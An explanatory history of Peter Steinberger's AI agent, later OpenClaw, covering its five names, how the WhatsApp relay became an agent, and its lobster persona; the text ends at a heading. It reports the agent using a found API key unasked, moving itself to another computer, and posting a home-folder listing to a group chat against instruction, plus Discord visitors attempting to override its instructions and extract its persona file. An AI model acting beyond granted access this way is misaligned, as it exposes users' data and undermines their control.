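# Clawdbot, Moltbot, OpenClaw: how Peter Steinberger's AI agent was built and why its name changed

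## Peter Steinberger and the project's five names

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger put the first version online on 24 November 2025, and over the next ten weeks he changed the project's name four times. According to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, it had 117,532 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 January 2026, the day of the last name change. Steinberger has worked at OpenAI since February 2026, and an independent foundation now looks after the software.

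In November 2025, the project was called Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay. The name Clawdbot came about six weeks later, after another name, CLAWDIS. Many short accounts wrongly start with Clawdbot. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an explainer from the United Nations University, says the software first appeared under that name in November 2025. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, a profile for Fortune, also begins the list of names with Clawdbot.

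Steinberger's own announcement of the final name makes this mistake easy. In that post on the OpenClaw site, he mentioned that the project began as "WhatsApp Relay", but he started his list of names with Clawd, which he dated to November 2025, and left out CLAWDIS. Clawd was the lobster character of his personal assistant, and anyone who reads it as short for Clawdbot will date Clawdbot to November too. He counted differently in a February interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he called OpenClaw "name number five" (*Transcript for OpenClaw*).

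### Models, agents and repositories

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. A model on its own only produces text, but an AI agent adds software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it on a computer, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next command. This repeats until the task is done or the model stops without finishing it. For example, an agent asked whether its user is free on Friday might run a calendar program, read the output and send back a one-line answer. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steinberger compared this loop to "Hello World", the trivial first exercise in most programming courses, and said he had taken a conference audience in Paris through building one.

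Many of the commands that agents run are ones that programmers type into a terminal, a window that accepts typed commands and prints text in reply. This suits a language model because all the input and output is text. A program used this way has a command-line interface, or CLI, and the abbreviation appears in the first title of Steinberger's project, "Warelay — WhatsApp Relay CLI (Twilio)". (Twilio is a company that lets programs send and receive phone messages.) Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is also a terminal program.

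Open source means that the license lets anyone read, copy and change the code. The code sits in a repository, a folder of files in which a program called Git records every change. Each saved change, or commit, has a date, a time and an identifier, so anyone can look up what a file contained on a given day. GitHub hosts repositories on the web, and people with an account can give one a star. Stars measure attention more than use, because many people star projects they never install, and people can run a project without starring it.

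GitHub also displays a file called the README on a repository's front page. The README's first line is normally the project's title. When the title changes, Git keeps the old version and the time of the edit, so we can date the names without relying on anyone's memory.

### Steinberger before November 2025

Steinberger comes from rural Austria. By Roytburg's account, he became obsessed with computers at 14, when a summer guest introduced him to a PC, and later studied software engineering at the Vienna University of Technology. According to his biography on Speaker Deck, a site for conference slides, he also taught iPhone and Mac programming at the same university and worked as a senior engineer at a start-up in San Francisco.

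The product that made Steinberger's name began as a favor to a friend who needed to show a PDF on an iPad. Steinberger found the existing tools poor. PSPDFKit's *Swift by Sundell Podcast with Peter Steinberger* describes the result as a one-off client job that he did while waiting for his American visa. It sold, and when the visa came through, he tried to keep the product going alongside a job at a start-up. He told an interviewer for Semaphore, a software company, that he worked at the start-up by day and on his own product at night and on weekends, until his manager asked whether he was all right.

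The product was PSPDFKit, code that other companies build into their apps to let people view, mark up and sign documents. By 2021, nearly a billion people in more than 150 countries were using apps that contained it, according to PSPDFKit (2021), which listed Dropbox, IBM and Volkswagen among its customers. Steinberger has since cited the name as evidence that he is bad at naming things, because it doesn't roll off the tongue either.

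On 30 September 2021, PSPDFKit announced an investment of more than €100 million led by Insight Partners, a New York investment firm. In the same release, it said that Steinberger and his co-founder, Martin Schürrer, were stepping back from full-time work but would stay "significantly invested". The chief executive confirmed that the deal had closed by the end of that year when PSPDFKit reported its results for 2022. Roytburg puts the exit in 2023, which does not fit the release or Steinberger's GitHub profile, which listed the company as "exited 2021". The usual summary, that Steinberger worked on the company for 13 years and sold it for €100 million, is roughly right, but the company also meant the money to pay for growth and acquisitions, so the figure does not show how much he personally received.

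The 13 years are Steinberger's own figure, which is hard to reconcile with the other dates. An older website of his says he was chief executive from 2011 to 2019 and then moved to researching new products. Even counting from 2011 to the Insight deal gives only ten years. He may be including the later period when he still held shares.

In *Finding My Spark Again*, Steinberger wrote that the company had become his identity and that he was "very broken" after selling his shares. He went to parties and to therapy, took the hallucinogenic drink ayahuasca, moved to another country and still felt empty. In the Fridman interview, he attributed the burnout more to conflicts with his co-founders and high-stress situations with customers than to long hours. He had already spent two years making himself unnecessary to the company. When he was finally able to leave, he would sit in front of a screen,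 unable to write code, so he booked a one-way trip to Madrid.

Steinberger returned to programming in 2025 after about three years away, at first intending to change fields. In *A New Beginning*, he announced that he was leaving Apple software, his specialty for over a decade, for web technology, and that he was enjoying being a beginner again. One of the languages he was learning was TypeScript, in which he later built most of OpenClaw.

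AI tools soon mattered more than the switch to the web. Roytburg dates the turn to April 2025, when Steinberger tried to build a small program for analyzing Twitter and found that a model could now handle the repetitive parts of the coding. His verdict on Claude Code, the first of these tools he used, was "not great, but it was good". He tried Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, then returned to Claude Code as his main tool. He liked to run several agents side by side, so he kept hitting his account limits. At one point he had about seven subscriptions and was using up roughly one a day. At the end of July, after Anthropic introduced weekly limits, he looked into running a large open model on his own hardware. He concluded that Claude Code was still well ahead, according to a summary of his post in Waylon Walker's reader, a public feed that keeps dated entries for Steinberger's blog.

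He published many small tools in these months, most of them for his own convenience. One tracked how much of his Claude allowance he had used. Another, VibeTunnel, showed a Mac's terminal in a web browser. He and others built it in a day with Claude Code in about mid-June, and he advertised it on his blog as a way for people to check on their agents and give them commands while away from their desks. This was close to the idea behind OpenClaw, though users still had to read a terminal on their phones.

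Steinberger told Fridman that he had wanted an AI personal assistant since April. In an early experiment, he loaded his WhatsApp messages into one of OpenAI's models and asked questions about them, including what made a particular friendship meaningful. Some of the answers moved his friends to tears, but he dropped the idea because he assumed the large AI companies were all working on it. By November none of them had released what he wanted, so he spent an hour connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code himself.

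### The names by date

In May 2026, while preparing a short talk for PyCon US, a programming conference, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) decided to count the names OpenClaw had had. His script went through the README's Git history and printed each version of the first line with its commit time. Most of the 15 entries record changes of wording, such as the removal of "Twilio" on the second day, and the rest give the names. The table converts his times to Vienna and New York time.

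| Name in the README | Vienna | New York | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warelay | 24 Nov 2025, 11:23 | 24 Nov 2025, 05:23 | about 9 days |
| CLAWDIS | 3 Dec 2025, 16:45 | 3 Dec 2025, 10:45 | about 32 days |
| CLAWDBOT, later Clawdbot | 4 Jan 2026, 15:32 | 4 Jan 2026, 09:32 | about 23 days |
| Moltbot | 27 Jan 2026, 19:37 | 27 Jan 2026, 13:37 | about 56 hours |
| OpenClaw | 30 Jan 2026, 03:15 | 29 Jan 2026, 21:15 | since then |

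Willison lists six names, with CLAWDBOT and Clawdbot as separate entries. But the change on 10 January affected only the capitals, as did Warelay's change to lower case on its first afternoon, so five is the more sensible count. Steinberger also counts five.

The project's description changed at different times from its name. CLAWDIS was first described as a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and the description added Telegram on 8 December. On 19 December, while the project was still called CLAWDIS, the description became "Personal AI Assistant", and it kept those words through the next three names. Steinberger was therefore not announcing a different kind of product when he renamed the project twice at the end of January.

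A README date is good evidence that someone had written the new name into the project's main file by that time. It is weaker evidence of when the name reached GitHub, because a commit can sit on its author's computer for a while before the author uploads it. The date also comes from that computer's clock, which could be wrong. GitHub's record, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, shows that the repository was created at 11:16 Vienna time on 24 November, between six and seven minutes before the first README, so the clock was about right for the first entry.

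The edit also doesn't show when Steinberger chose a name, bought a web address or renamed an account. Some chronologies date Clawdbot to 2 January 2026, two days before the README edit. Both dates could be correct if the name was in use elsewhere first. According to the project's own history on the OpenClaw documentation site, Steinberger settled on Moltbot at 6:14am on 27 January, but the history gives no time zone. The README changed four to thirteen hours later, depending on whether that was San Francisco time, Vienna time or something in between. For OpenClaw, the README changed first, an hour and three quarters before the team gathered for the move at 4am GMT on 30 January, according to the same history.

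That last edit also explains some disagreement over the date. It was the small hours of 30 January in Vienna and still the evening of 29 January in New York. The project uses 30 January.

Another problem with using the history page as a source for names is that someone has evidently replaced the old names with the new one throughout. In the current version, the community picks "OpenClaw" on 27 January, three days too early, and the assistant was "then OpenClaw" in early December. An older copy, titled "The Lore of CLAWDIS (2025)", survives on a mirror of the code. It was committed 11 seconds after the README edit that introduced the CLAWDIS name. Like the current page, it opens with Warelay.

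## How the WhatsApp relay worked and became an agent

Before Warelay, Steinberger had built two tools that each did part of what he wanted. In spring 2025 he had a model that could answer questions about his friendships but do nothing else. By summer he could send his computer commands from his phone, but only by typing into a terminal.

For the WhatsApp experiment he used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that could read about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. He later told Gergely Orosz, host of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, that he had wanted a more active assistant, one that would ask how an evening with a friend had gone, or point out that he hadn't texted someone in three weeks and that this person was in town. According to Versolexis' *The creator of Clawd*, an automatic transcript of the interview, he felt in the summer that the models weren't quite good enough yet.

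VibeTunnel did let him act on the computer, and it grew quickly. In *VibeTunnel's first AI-anniversary*, Steinberger counted 2,842 commits from 32 contributors in the first month. He spent almost two months on it. In notes for a conference talk, he recalled that it became good enough that he caught himself coding on his phone while out with friends, and that he decided to stop, mostly for his mental health.

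Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that neither experiment had felt like the right answer. He waited for the AI labs to build such an assistant, but they didn't, so he returned to the idea in November, when better models were available. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.5, which he considered perfect for general agent work. He preferred Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for programming, so he had Codex write the relay and Claude answer the messages.

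### One message through the prototype

Claude Code normally opens a session in the terminal and waits for the user to type. With the option -p, short for "print", it takes one instruction, carries it out, prints the answer and closes. Another program can then use it like any other command, and Steinberger's relay did exactly that. Suppose he sent the question "Am I free on Friday evening?" from his phone:

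1. WhatsApp delivered the message to the relay, a small program running on his Mac.
2. The relay started Claude Code with -p and passed it the text of the message.
3. Claude Code worked through the question with Anthropic's model, running a calendar program along the way, until the model had an answer.
4. Claude Code printed the answer and closed, and the relay captured the printed text.
5. The relay sent that text back through WhatsApp.

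Anthropic had already built everything in step 3, so Steinberger only had to relay text to and from it. This let him finish in an hour and still have something that felt powerful. Claude Code could also use the command-line tools he had been writing all year.

Claude Code closed after every answer, so the relay stored an identifier for each conversation and told Claude Code to resume that conversation when the next message came in. Sending "/new" started a fresh conversation. In the configuration Steinberger published with the warelay setup guide of 27 November 2025, a conversation expired after seven days without a message from him.

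This design was also slow. Steinberger told Fridman that every reply had to wait for Claude Code to start up again. The relay handled one Claude run at a time, so a second message had to wait for the first to finish. His configuration lengthened the delays by putting "ultrathink", an instruction to reason at greater length, before each message. A run could take up to 15 minutes before the relay timed out. Meanwhile, the relay made WhatsApp show its typing indicator.

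### Two ways into WhatsApp

The README titles that Willison collected show how the connection to WhatsApp changed in the first two days. The title included Twilio on 24 November. Just before 1 pm the next day, it included the phrase "Twilio-backed or QR-linked", and two hours later it included neither term.

Twilio was the official route, meant for businesses. The relay could check Twilio for new messages every few seconds, or Twilio could notify the relay, which required the home computer to have a public web address. Twilio also reported whether a message had reached its recipient. But Meta, which owns WhatsApp, limits what businesses may send to customers. Steinberger was messaging only himself, but he did it so often that Meta blocked the number.

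He switched to Baileys, an open-source library whose developers had worked out how WhatsApp's own apps communicate. The relay now appeared to WhatsApp as another of the user's devices. The user scanned a QR code with a phone, as people do when they open WhatsApp in a desktop browser, and messages then reached the relay directly. This took less setup, but Steinberger cautioned in the warelay README that WhatsApp might slow down or log out a personal account that sent automated messages. He also recommended a second phone number for the assistant, because if users linked their own number, everything their friends wrote to them would go to Claude.

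Steinberger's accounts don't agree on which connection the one-hour version used. His talk notes describe the first version as Baileys plus Claude Code in one place, but in another he says he began with Twilio. The README titles support Twilio as the first published version. When he names Baileys, he may be thinking of the first version he used regularly.

Steinberger spent several more hours adding support for images. He relied on them heavily when working with agents, because a cropped screenshot often explained a problem faster than a paragraph, and he wanted to photograph a poster in the street and ask whether he was free that day. Since the relay passed Claude Code a line of text, he had it save each picture as a temporary file and include the file's location so that the model could open it. To send a picture back, the model wrote a line with the word MEDIA and a file's location, and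 the relay attached that file to the WhatsApp message. He also had to handle several pictures at once and, as the README describes, files too large to send.

### The voice message in Marrakesh

Soon after getting images to work, Steinberger went to Marrakesh with friends for a birthday. The mobile internet was unreliable, but WhatsApp works on a very weak connection. His phone only had to send and receive short messages, because Claude Code ran on a computer that already had the files and programs. He used the assistant to translate, explain things and find places to eat.

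Steinberger was once in a hurry and sent a voice message asking about a restaurant instead of typing the question. The typing indicator appeared, which puzzled him because, besides text, he had built support only for images. The assistant then answered as though he had typed the question. He asked it how it had done this, and he has retold its explanation in at least five places.

The relay's code was written to handle images, but Baileys passed on any file, so the recording reached Claude Code without an extension, the ending such as ".jpg" that normally indicates a file's type. The model instead checked the file's header, the first few characters that identify many formats, and found that it was Opus audio, which WhatsApp uses for voice messages. It then converted the recording to a more common format with ffmpeg, a free audio and video program.

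It next looked for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, which can run on a user's own computer, but Whisper wasn't installed. The model did find an OpenAI key on the machine. Such a key works like a password that lets a program use a paid service and charge the owner's account. The model used curl, a standard command for sending data over the internet, to send the recording to OpenAI's transcription service. It got the text back and answered the question.

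The versions differ slightly. In Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger on Building Clawdbot* (2026), a summary of an interview for GitHub, the model tried to install Whisper and failed, while in Steinberger's own notes it only found that Whisper was missing. All the versions rely on the model's later explanation to Steinberger, and such explanations are sometimes wrong. The main point is still hard to doubt, because the assistant answered a spoken question, the relay had no way to transcribe speech, and the steps described would have worked.

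The date of the message is less certain. Steinberger says he was on a weekend trip, but the repository went online on a Monday, and by the evening of Thursday 27 November the setup guide included an option for transcribing voice messages and a link to a post about talking with the assistant. If the relay really had no audio support when he sent the message, he sent it before then. He may have left early for the weekend, or he may have been using the code before he published it.

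Each of these steps is routine for a programmer, but Steinberger was surprised that the model took them without being asked. Most programs respond to an unsupported file with an error message because they can only do what their authors prepared them to do. Claude Code could run any command on the Mac, so the model could find its own way to handle the file. Steinberger thinks this ability comes from training on code, since becoming good at programming means becoming good at solving problems in general. He was also impressed that the model chose the online service, because downloading a speech model to the Mac would have made the reply too slow.

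Critics saw a security risk because the model had found a credential and used it without asking. Steinberger replied that he had put the key there for the assistant to use, according to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), a summary of his interview with OpenAI's Romain Huet. That answers the complaint about the key, but he had also given the model much broader access. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs commands that could do damage. Nobody was at the keyboard to respond, and Steinberger's published configuration turned off these requests with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The guide, which he wrote with the assistant's help, began by warning that the model might delete files or send emails by mistake, and advised beginners to leave the option out until they trusted the setup.

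During the same weeks, the assistant also used this access to work across Steinberger's computers. When he joked in Marrakesh that someone might steal the laptop, it found his private network and moved itself to his computer in London. He also had it wake him up. It connected from London to the MacBook in Morocco and turned on music when he didn't respond.

On 3 December his friend Mario Zechner, who had helped build VibeTunnel, tested the assistant by asking it in a group chat to run "find ~", which lists every file in the user's home folder, and post the output. According to that day's CLAWDIS lore page, the assistant did so, and everyone in the chat could read the list. The model used its access to the computer for Zechner just as it had for its owner in Marrakesh.

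### What turned the relay into an agent

By the definition used so far, the prototype already contained an agent, Claude Code, and the relay only connected it to WhatsApp. Over the next two months, Steinberger added the parts that made the whole system behave like a single assistant, and he replaced Claude Code.

Almost at once, the assistant began to act without a message from Steinberger. By 27 November, the relay was starting Claude every ten minutes with a fixed prompt that he called a heartbeat. The model could check the battery, the calendar for the next two hours or the inbox. If nothing needed attention, it replied with an agreed code word, and the relay sent nothing to his phone. Otherwise he received a message. The wake-up alarm in Morocco depended on the heartbeat.

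The assistant's memory was kept in ordinary text files. It had its own folder on the Mac, and at the start of each conversation it read one file about Steinberger and another with its earlier notes. A model doesn't learn from its conversations while people use it, so anything it needs to remember has to be in the text it receives. The files stayed on the user's own computer, where the user could open and correct them. Steinberger later added a database that could search stored text by meaning. A separate file, SOUL.md, set the assistant's character.

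In early December, two weeks after the one-hour prototype, Steinberger removed Claude Code, the software's original core. It had been one of several agents that the relay could start, but according to the CLAWDIS README of 7 December 2025, only Pi still worked. Pi is a coding agent by Zechner that does the same job as Claude Code but isn't tied to Anthropic, so the assistant could go on using Claude models through it. The software's name was still a pun on Claude.

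Steinberger now described the project as a gateway. According to the CLAWDIS README of 19 December 2025, it connected WhatsApp and Telegram to a coding agent on the same computer. Because the gateway sat between the chat apps and the agent, Steinberger could add an app without changing the agent. According to the README of 13 December, the gateway labeled each message with its app, sender and time before passing it on. The model could therefore tell a Telegram message from a WhatsApp one, and the gateway always sent the answer back to the app the question came from.

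A contributor known as Shadow sent Steinberger a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that added support for Discord, a chat service organized around large group servers. At first Steinberger thought it didn't belong in a WhatsApp relay. He changed his mind because he wanted to show the assistant to people without giving his phone number to strangers. On the Fridman podcast, he agreed that the project was still called Warelay when the request came in. The README of 19 December mentions only WhatsApp and Telegram in its introduction to the gateway, so either he took several weeks to accept the change or the request came later than he remembers.

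The software at that point replied to every message, which suited private chats but made the assistant a nuisance in groups. Steinberger gave the model a special reply that meant silence, which the gateway discarded, much as it did with the code word for heartbeats. He also worked on queues, which decide what happens when new messages arrive while the agent is still handling an earlier one.

These changes to the code were fundamental because Steinberger had first assumed one agent and one chat service. He told Orosz that Codex took about three hours to make the code handle several, and that he would have needed two weeks to do it himself.

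The agent could also change its own program. For a long time, the only way to install the software was to copy the repository, build the program and run it, which left the complete source code on the user's computer. Steinberger made sure the agent had the locations of this code and its documentation, and the name of the model it was using. If users disliked something, they could ask the agent to rewrite it. He told Fridman that this came more from his own way of working than from a plan. When something broke, he would ask the agent which tools it could see and what error it was getting, then tell it to read the source code and find the cause.

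The agent improved itself by editing the TypeScript files around the language model, while the model stayed the same. People who had never programmed could now get a new feature by describing it, and many sent their changes back to the project as pull requests. Steinberger welcomed these but began calling them "prompt requests", because he often found the request more useful than the code and had his own agents build the feature again.

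In *OpenClaw*, the developer Felix Krause describes joining a WhatsApp group with Steinberger and the bot on 13 December and watching the bot gain new abilities while they talked. It listed a wake word, cameras, a screen, an iPhone app and a voice, and thanked Steinberger for the four Codex sessions that were upgrading it. Krause installed the software on his main Mac six days later.

### The public bot and the growth in January

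Few people had noticed the assistant by then. Steinberger told Orosz that friends who saw it in use were hooked, while his Twitter posts about it got a muted response. He attributed the difference to the assistant being a new kind of product that people had to experience. In early January 2026 he let strangers try it by setting up a public Discord server and adding his own assistant, which still had full access to his computer.

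On WhatsApp, the relay had blocked messages from any phone number not on an approved list before they reached the model. On Discord, Steinberger instead instructed the model to obey only him, and he hadn't yet built a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach. Other people's messages still reached the model, and some people tried to get it to ignore the instruction. Others watched him use it to check his cameras, play music and look at his screen to see whether his coding agents had finished. He was also using the assistant to help build itself, so visitors could see new features being added.

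After one busy night, Steinberger shut the bot down and went to bed. He had forgotten that his Mac was set to restart any program on a certain list if it stopped, and the bot was running again within five seconds. In the morning he found it had answered 800 messages. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the Huet interview, people had pasted in long blocks of code to trick the bot, and it had refused to read them and made fun of the senders. Nobody extracted its persona file, which Steinberger kept secret partly as a test. This gave him some confidence, though he still called such attacks an unsolved problem. He later moved the bot into a sandbox with almost no programs, where it wrote its own crude replacement for curl.

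Video makers took up the project at about the same time. Steinberger says the first well-known one became a fan on 1 January. A second published a video about Steinberger's long list of command-line tools and called him insane. Steinberger told Orosz that the repository had gone from about 100 stars to 3,300 in a week. He credits the Discord bot most for this growth, and it's plausible that a live demonstration convinced people whom his posts hadn't. But the videos reached a different and probably larger audience in the same weeks, and there are no figures for how much each contributed.

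The star count rose fastest at the end of January. InfoQ's *ClawdBot Founder Interview* gives it as 20,800. The article is undated, but it draws on the GitHub interview of 24 January and links to the repository under the Clawdbot name, so it probably appeared before the rename on 27 January. The Ecosyste.ms record shows 117,532 stars by 30 January, a gain of nearly 97,000 in less than a week. The announcement of the final name, OpenClaw, also reported 2 million visitors in a single week, without specifying what they had visited. Anthropic's request for a new name, the change to Moltbot and the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, all came that week, so the software wasn't the only thing attracting people.

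Steinberger's own output rose as well. Fridman put it at 6,600 commits in January, or about 213 a day, which fits the 200 to 300 a day in Stellar Moments' summary of the GitHub interview. He made 600 on one day. He worked with four to ten agents at once, depending on how well he had slept. Codex wrote or rewrote every line, and he didn't read all of the code. A commit can be a one-line correction or a new feature, so these figures are a better measure of his pace than of how much he finished.

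Some of the new users also put the software's web server on the open internet, though the documentation warned against it. Steinberger had built the server for private networks, without the login protection that a public site needs. Security researchers rated the missing protection 10 out of 10 for severity. Steinberger said in the Huet interview that he hadn't built the server for public use, but he brought in a security specialist to keep users from harming themselves.

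## How the assistant became a lobster called Clawd

The bot that strangers spent a night trying to trick on Discord was called Clawd, and its backstory was that it was a lobster from space. Clawd was Steinberger's personal assistant, and only he had it. It consisted of a Claude model and the text files that held its memories, instructions and character. The software that connected it to the chat apps, which anyone could install, was called first Warelay, then CLAWDIS, then Clawdbot.

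Steinberger could change the program without changing Clawd's files, and vice versa. In early December he replaced Claude Code, the core of the program, with Pi, and Clawd kept the same files. If he had deleted the files, the program would still have run, but the assistant would have had no information about him.

The project's documentation includes a lore page, a joking history that changes with each new name. The version from the Moltbot days dates the name Clawd from 25 November 2025 to 27 January 2026, when the character became Molty. If those dates are right, Clawd came a day after the repository, eight days before the name CLAWDIS and nearly six weeks before Clawdbot, so the software got its lobster names from the assistant. This page is the only source for the exact day and was written two months later, but Clawd certainly existed by 3 December, the date of the first lore page.

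People often confused the two. In the WhatsApp group that Krause joined on 13 December, the wake word was "Hey Clawdis", and Krause used that name for the bot in his captions, but the bot called itself Clawd. It also wrote "LOBSTER BRO!" and described a future in which it and Krause's bot would chat directly, for instance about when Steinberger had last slept.

### A manner for WhatsApp

Clawd began with Steinberger's dislike of his assistant's tone. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the assistant had no personality at first and was simply Claude Code, very friendly and inclined to flatter. Its WhatsApp replies appeared alongside messages from his friends, and friends don't write like that. He especially hated "You're absolutely right", a phrase Claude models used so often that programmers joked about it.

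Steinberger told the agent how he wanted it to talk to him, then had it write its own instructions and give itself a name. The instructions went into AGENTS.md, a text file that coding agents read when they start work. Programmers normally use it for practical notes, such as how to test a project. Steinberger thinks the agent also picked up some of its manner from him, which is plausible because much of the text the model was continuing was his own messages.

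The software puts the contents of a persona file before the conversation, and the model produces a reply that fits all the text so far. If the file describes a blunt, teasing friend, a blunt, teasing reply fits best. The file doesn't change the model, so if the user removes it, the old manner returns in the next conversation.

As an invented example, suppose Steinberger asks an assistant with no persona file whether he is free on Friday evening. It might answer, "Great question! I've checked your calendar and you have no events on Friday evening. Would you like help planning something?" If a file told the model to text like a friend, keep it short, skip the compliments and tease him when he deserves it, the answer based on the same calendar might be, "Wide open. Third Friday running, just saying."

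Steinberger considers Claude Opus extremely good at taking on a character, but he prefers the drier Codex for programming, where he doesn't want to be entertained.

The assistant's public web page, Clawd, gives an idea of the character Steinberger wanted. It lists disagreeing when necessary and telling him what he needs to hear among the assistant's values, and describes the two as friends rather than boss and employee. The lobster joke also appears in the list of tools, where the entry for his smart lamps includes "lobster orange mood lighting". The assistant's voice messages used a synthetic voice that the page describes as young, British, male, warm and witty.

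Rules of conduct in such a file are less dependable than tone. They are also just text, and another message can lead the model to break them. When Clawd posted the list of Steinberger's files for Zechner on 3 December, Steinberger asked it in the chat what they had discussed about talking with people. Evidently he had already given it some instruction on this, and it hadn't followed it.

### The soul document

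Clawd's best-known file, SOUL.md, grew out of users' discovery that a Claude model would mention a text about its own values that Anthropic had not yet published. They fed fragments back to the model and asked it to continue, and after hundreds of tries they had a rough reconstruction. Steinberger says this was about two months before Anthropic published the document, which the company now calls a constitution. He was fascinated by the text and especially liked the hope it expressed that Claude would find meaning in its work.

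Steinberger sent the text to his assistant on WhatsApp, and it replied that the text felt "strangely familiar". Models readily produce remarks like that, although this text had in fact come from a Claude model. The conversation led him to suggest that Clawd should have a soul document too, covering its core values and how he wanted to work with an AI. He admits that the contents could have gone into AGENTS.md and that the separate file was just a nice touch. Clawd may edit the file if it tells him, though he would find out anyway because he can see the commands it runs.

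Steinberger keeps the file private but has described parts of it, including statements that the assistant isn't human and should be endlessly resourceful. The file also includes Clawd's promise not to "ascend" without Steinberger, which came from a conversation about *Her*, a film in which an AI assistant eventually leaves the man who loves it. On the podcast he asked for a page called soul.md and picked out a passage addressed to future sessions. One line reads, "I wrote this, but I won't remember writing it", which accurately describes how the assistant works. Steinberger said the passage gave him goose bumps, but he insisted that the assistant was still matrix calculations and not conscious.

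Steinberger and the assistant give different accounts of who wrote the soul file. He told Fridman that the agent wrote it, but the Clawd page credits Steinberger. The page is probably older, because it still lists CLAWDIS among the assistant's tools, but the model may well have written the page's first-person text, and it had no memory of the event beyond its notes. Most likely, Steinberger supplied the idea and the wishes, and the model wrote most of the sentences.

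The soul.md file existed by 3 December, when the CLAWDIS lore page listed it under "Sacred Texts", along with AGENTS.md, the memory files and peter.md, which held background on Steinberger.

Other people's assistants had none of this at first. Until late December, new users had to complete several steps by hand and ended up with what Steinberger called a bare-bones, very dry agent. He had Codex write template files, but the resulting agents were still dry. He then asked Clawd to rewrite the templates with some of its own personality, without giving everything away, and he liked the result. He described the new assistants as something like his agent's children. On the Moltbot lore page, USER.md had replaced peter.md in the list of sacred texts, which fits files meant for any user.

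### A pun and a pixel creature

In the OpenClaw announcement, Steinberger explained Clawd as a playful pun on "Claude" with a claw. The assistant's own page describes the name in nearly the same way, as "Claude with a 'w' and a lobster emoji". The pun explains how the name was formed but not who thought of it, and Claude Code already had a Clawd.

Stark's blog post *Clawd* (7 October 2025) described a small pixel creature in the style of 1980s computer graphics that appeared at the top of each new Claude Code session. Stark called it a recent addition and knew it as Clawd seven weeks before Steinberger's assistant got its name.

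Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*, which reproduces part of a Business Insider article, says the agent was named after the monster that users see when they reload Claude Code. The same article dates the creature to June 2024, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Code to the public until February 2025, so that date is either wrong or refers to something inside the company. October 2025 is a safer date for the mascot's public appearance under the name Clawd, though it probably debuted shortly before then.

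Steinberger had used Claude Code since April and had very likely seen its mascot by November. It is less clear whether he knew the mascot's name, which was still obscure. When Stark searched the web for the name's origin, he found only a character from 2010 called Clawd Wolf and news stories about a rare orange lobster named Jean-Clawd. The lobster's name shows how easily people come up with this pun without Anthropic's help. The agent could have done so too, as it was a Claude model looking for a name, and its training data probably predated the mascot.

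It still seems somewhat more likely that Steinberger borrowed the mascot's name than that the match was a coincidence, since his assistant ran on the program the mascot belonged to. The Business Insider passage states the borrowing as fact but doesn't quote him on it. His announcement and podcast interview don't mention the mascot, but that is only weak evidence against borrowing, because both came after Anthropic had objected to the name.

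The lobster probably wasn't borrowed, even if the name was. Stark called the creature a "cartoon blob", and Business Insider described it as a monster. When Steinberger tried to tell Fridman where the lobster came from, he broke off, apparently unsure, and said it had originally been a lobster in a TARDIS because he was a big *Doctor Who* fan. Fridman asked what a space lobster had to do with anything. Steinberger said he had wanted to make it weird and there was "no big grand plan".

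### CLAWDIS, the lobster's time machine

The software's second name, CLAWDIS, comes from the TARDIS, a time machine in the British television series *Doctor Who* that is disguised as a police telephone box and is much larger inside than out. Steinberger saw the harness, the software that passes messages to a model and runs its commands, as Clawd's TARDIS. He told Fridman that he couldn't call it that, presumably because the BBC owns the name.

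He made the change on 3 December in a single commit, whose message ends with "EXFOLIATE!" The commit also added a documentation landing page, guides to configuration and to connecting agents, a troubleshooting page, a security page and the lore page. The security page covered the lessons of that day's incident with Zechner.

The CLAWDIS lore page describes Warelay as a sensible name for a WhatsApp relay that worked fine. Then came Clawd, a space lobster "born from Claude's weights but raised on Peter's chaos". Clawd needed a home, but an ordinary TARDIS wouldn't do because he wasn't a Time Lord, the species that travels in them. The page explains the name CLAWDIS as CLAW + TARDIS. Its first five letters also spell the lobster's name.

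Most of the other jokes depend on knowing both the series and the software. "Bigger on the inside", which visitors to the TARDIS always remark on, appears with the figure 130,000 tokens. This is presumably how much text the assistant could take in at once, about 100,000 English words, or a full-length novel behind a small chat window. The GPT-4.1 experiment had a million tokens. The vessel is "definitely not stolen from Gallifrey", the planet where the Doctor stole his. The page also says that Steinberger gave a lobster shell access, a pun on the name for a program that carries out typed commands.

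"EXFOLIATE!" is the lobsters' answer to "Exterminate!", the cry of the armored villains called Daleks. The page's joke is that the lobsters' word promotes good skincare. Clawd sometimes sent it as a voice message. Exfoliating resembles molting, but nothing on the page is about molting, which became part of the story only with the January rename.

Parts of the page record the group chat on the day of the commit. Zechner claimed that he was having an affair in private messages, and Clawd checked the message logs and replied, "Nice try Mario". A joke about giving Clawd legs ended with prices for three robots, the most expensive being Boston Dynamics' Spot at $74,500. Clawd's creed lists what it must never do again, starting with posting directories to strangers, and includes a vow to use "heredoc for exclamation marks". In some shells, an exclamation mark inside a command has a special meaning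 and can garble the text, while a heredoc passes the text through unchanged. Clawd is fond of shouting "EXFOLIATE!", so it would often run into this problem.

Steinberger says a model generates nearly all his documentation from his prompts, so it may have written much of the page. The page is still the best evidence for what the name meant, because it dates from the hour of the change. OpenClaw's *Credits*, a later page in the software package, describes Clawd as the space lobster "who demanded a better name". This fits Steinberger's habit of discussing names with the assistant, but it could also be a joke.

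### From CLAWDIS to Clawdbot

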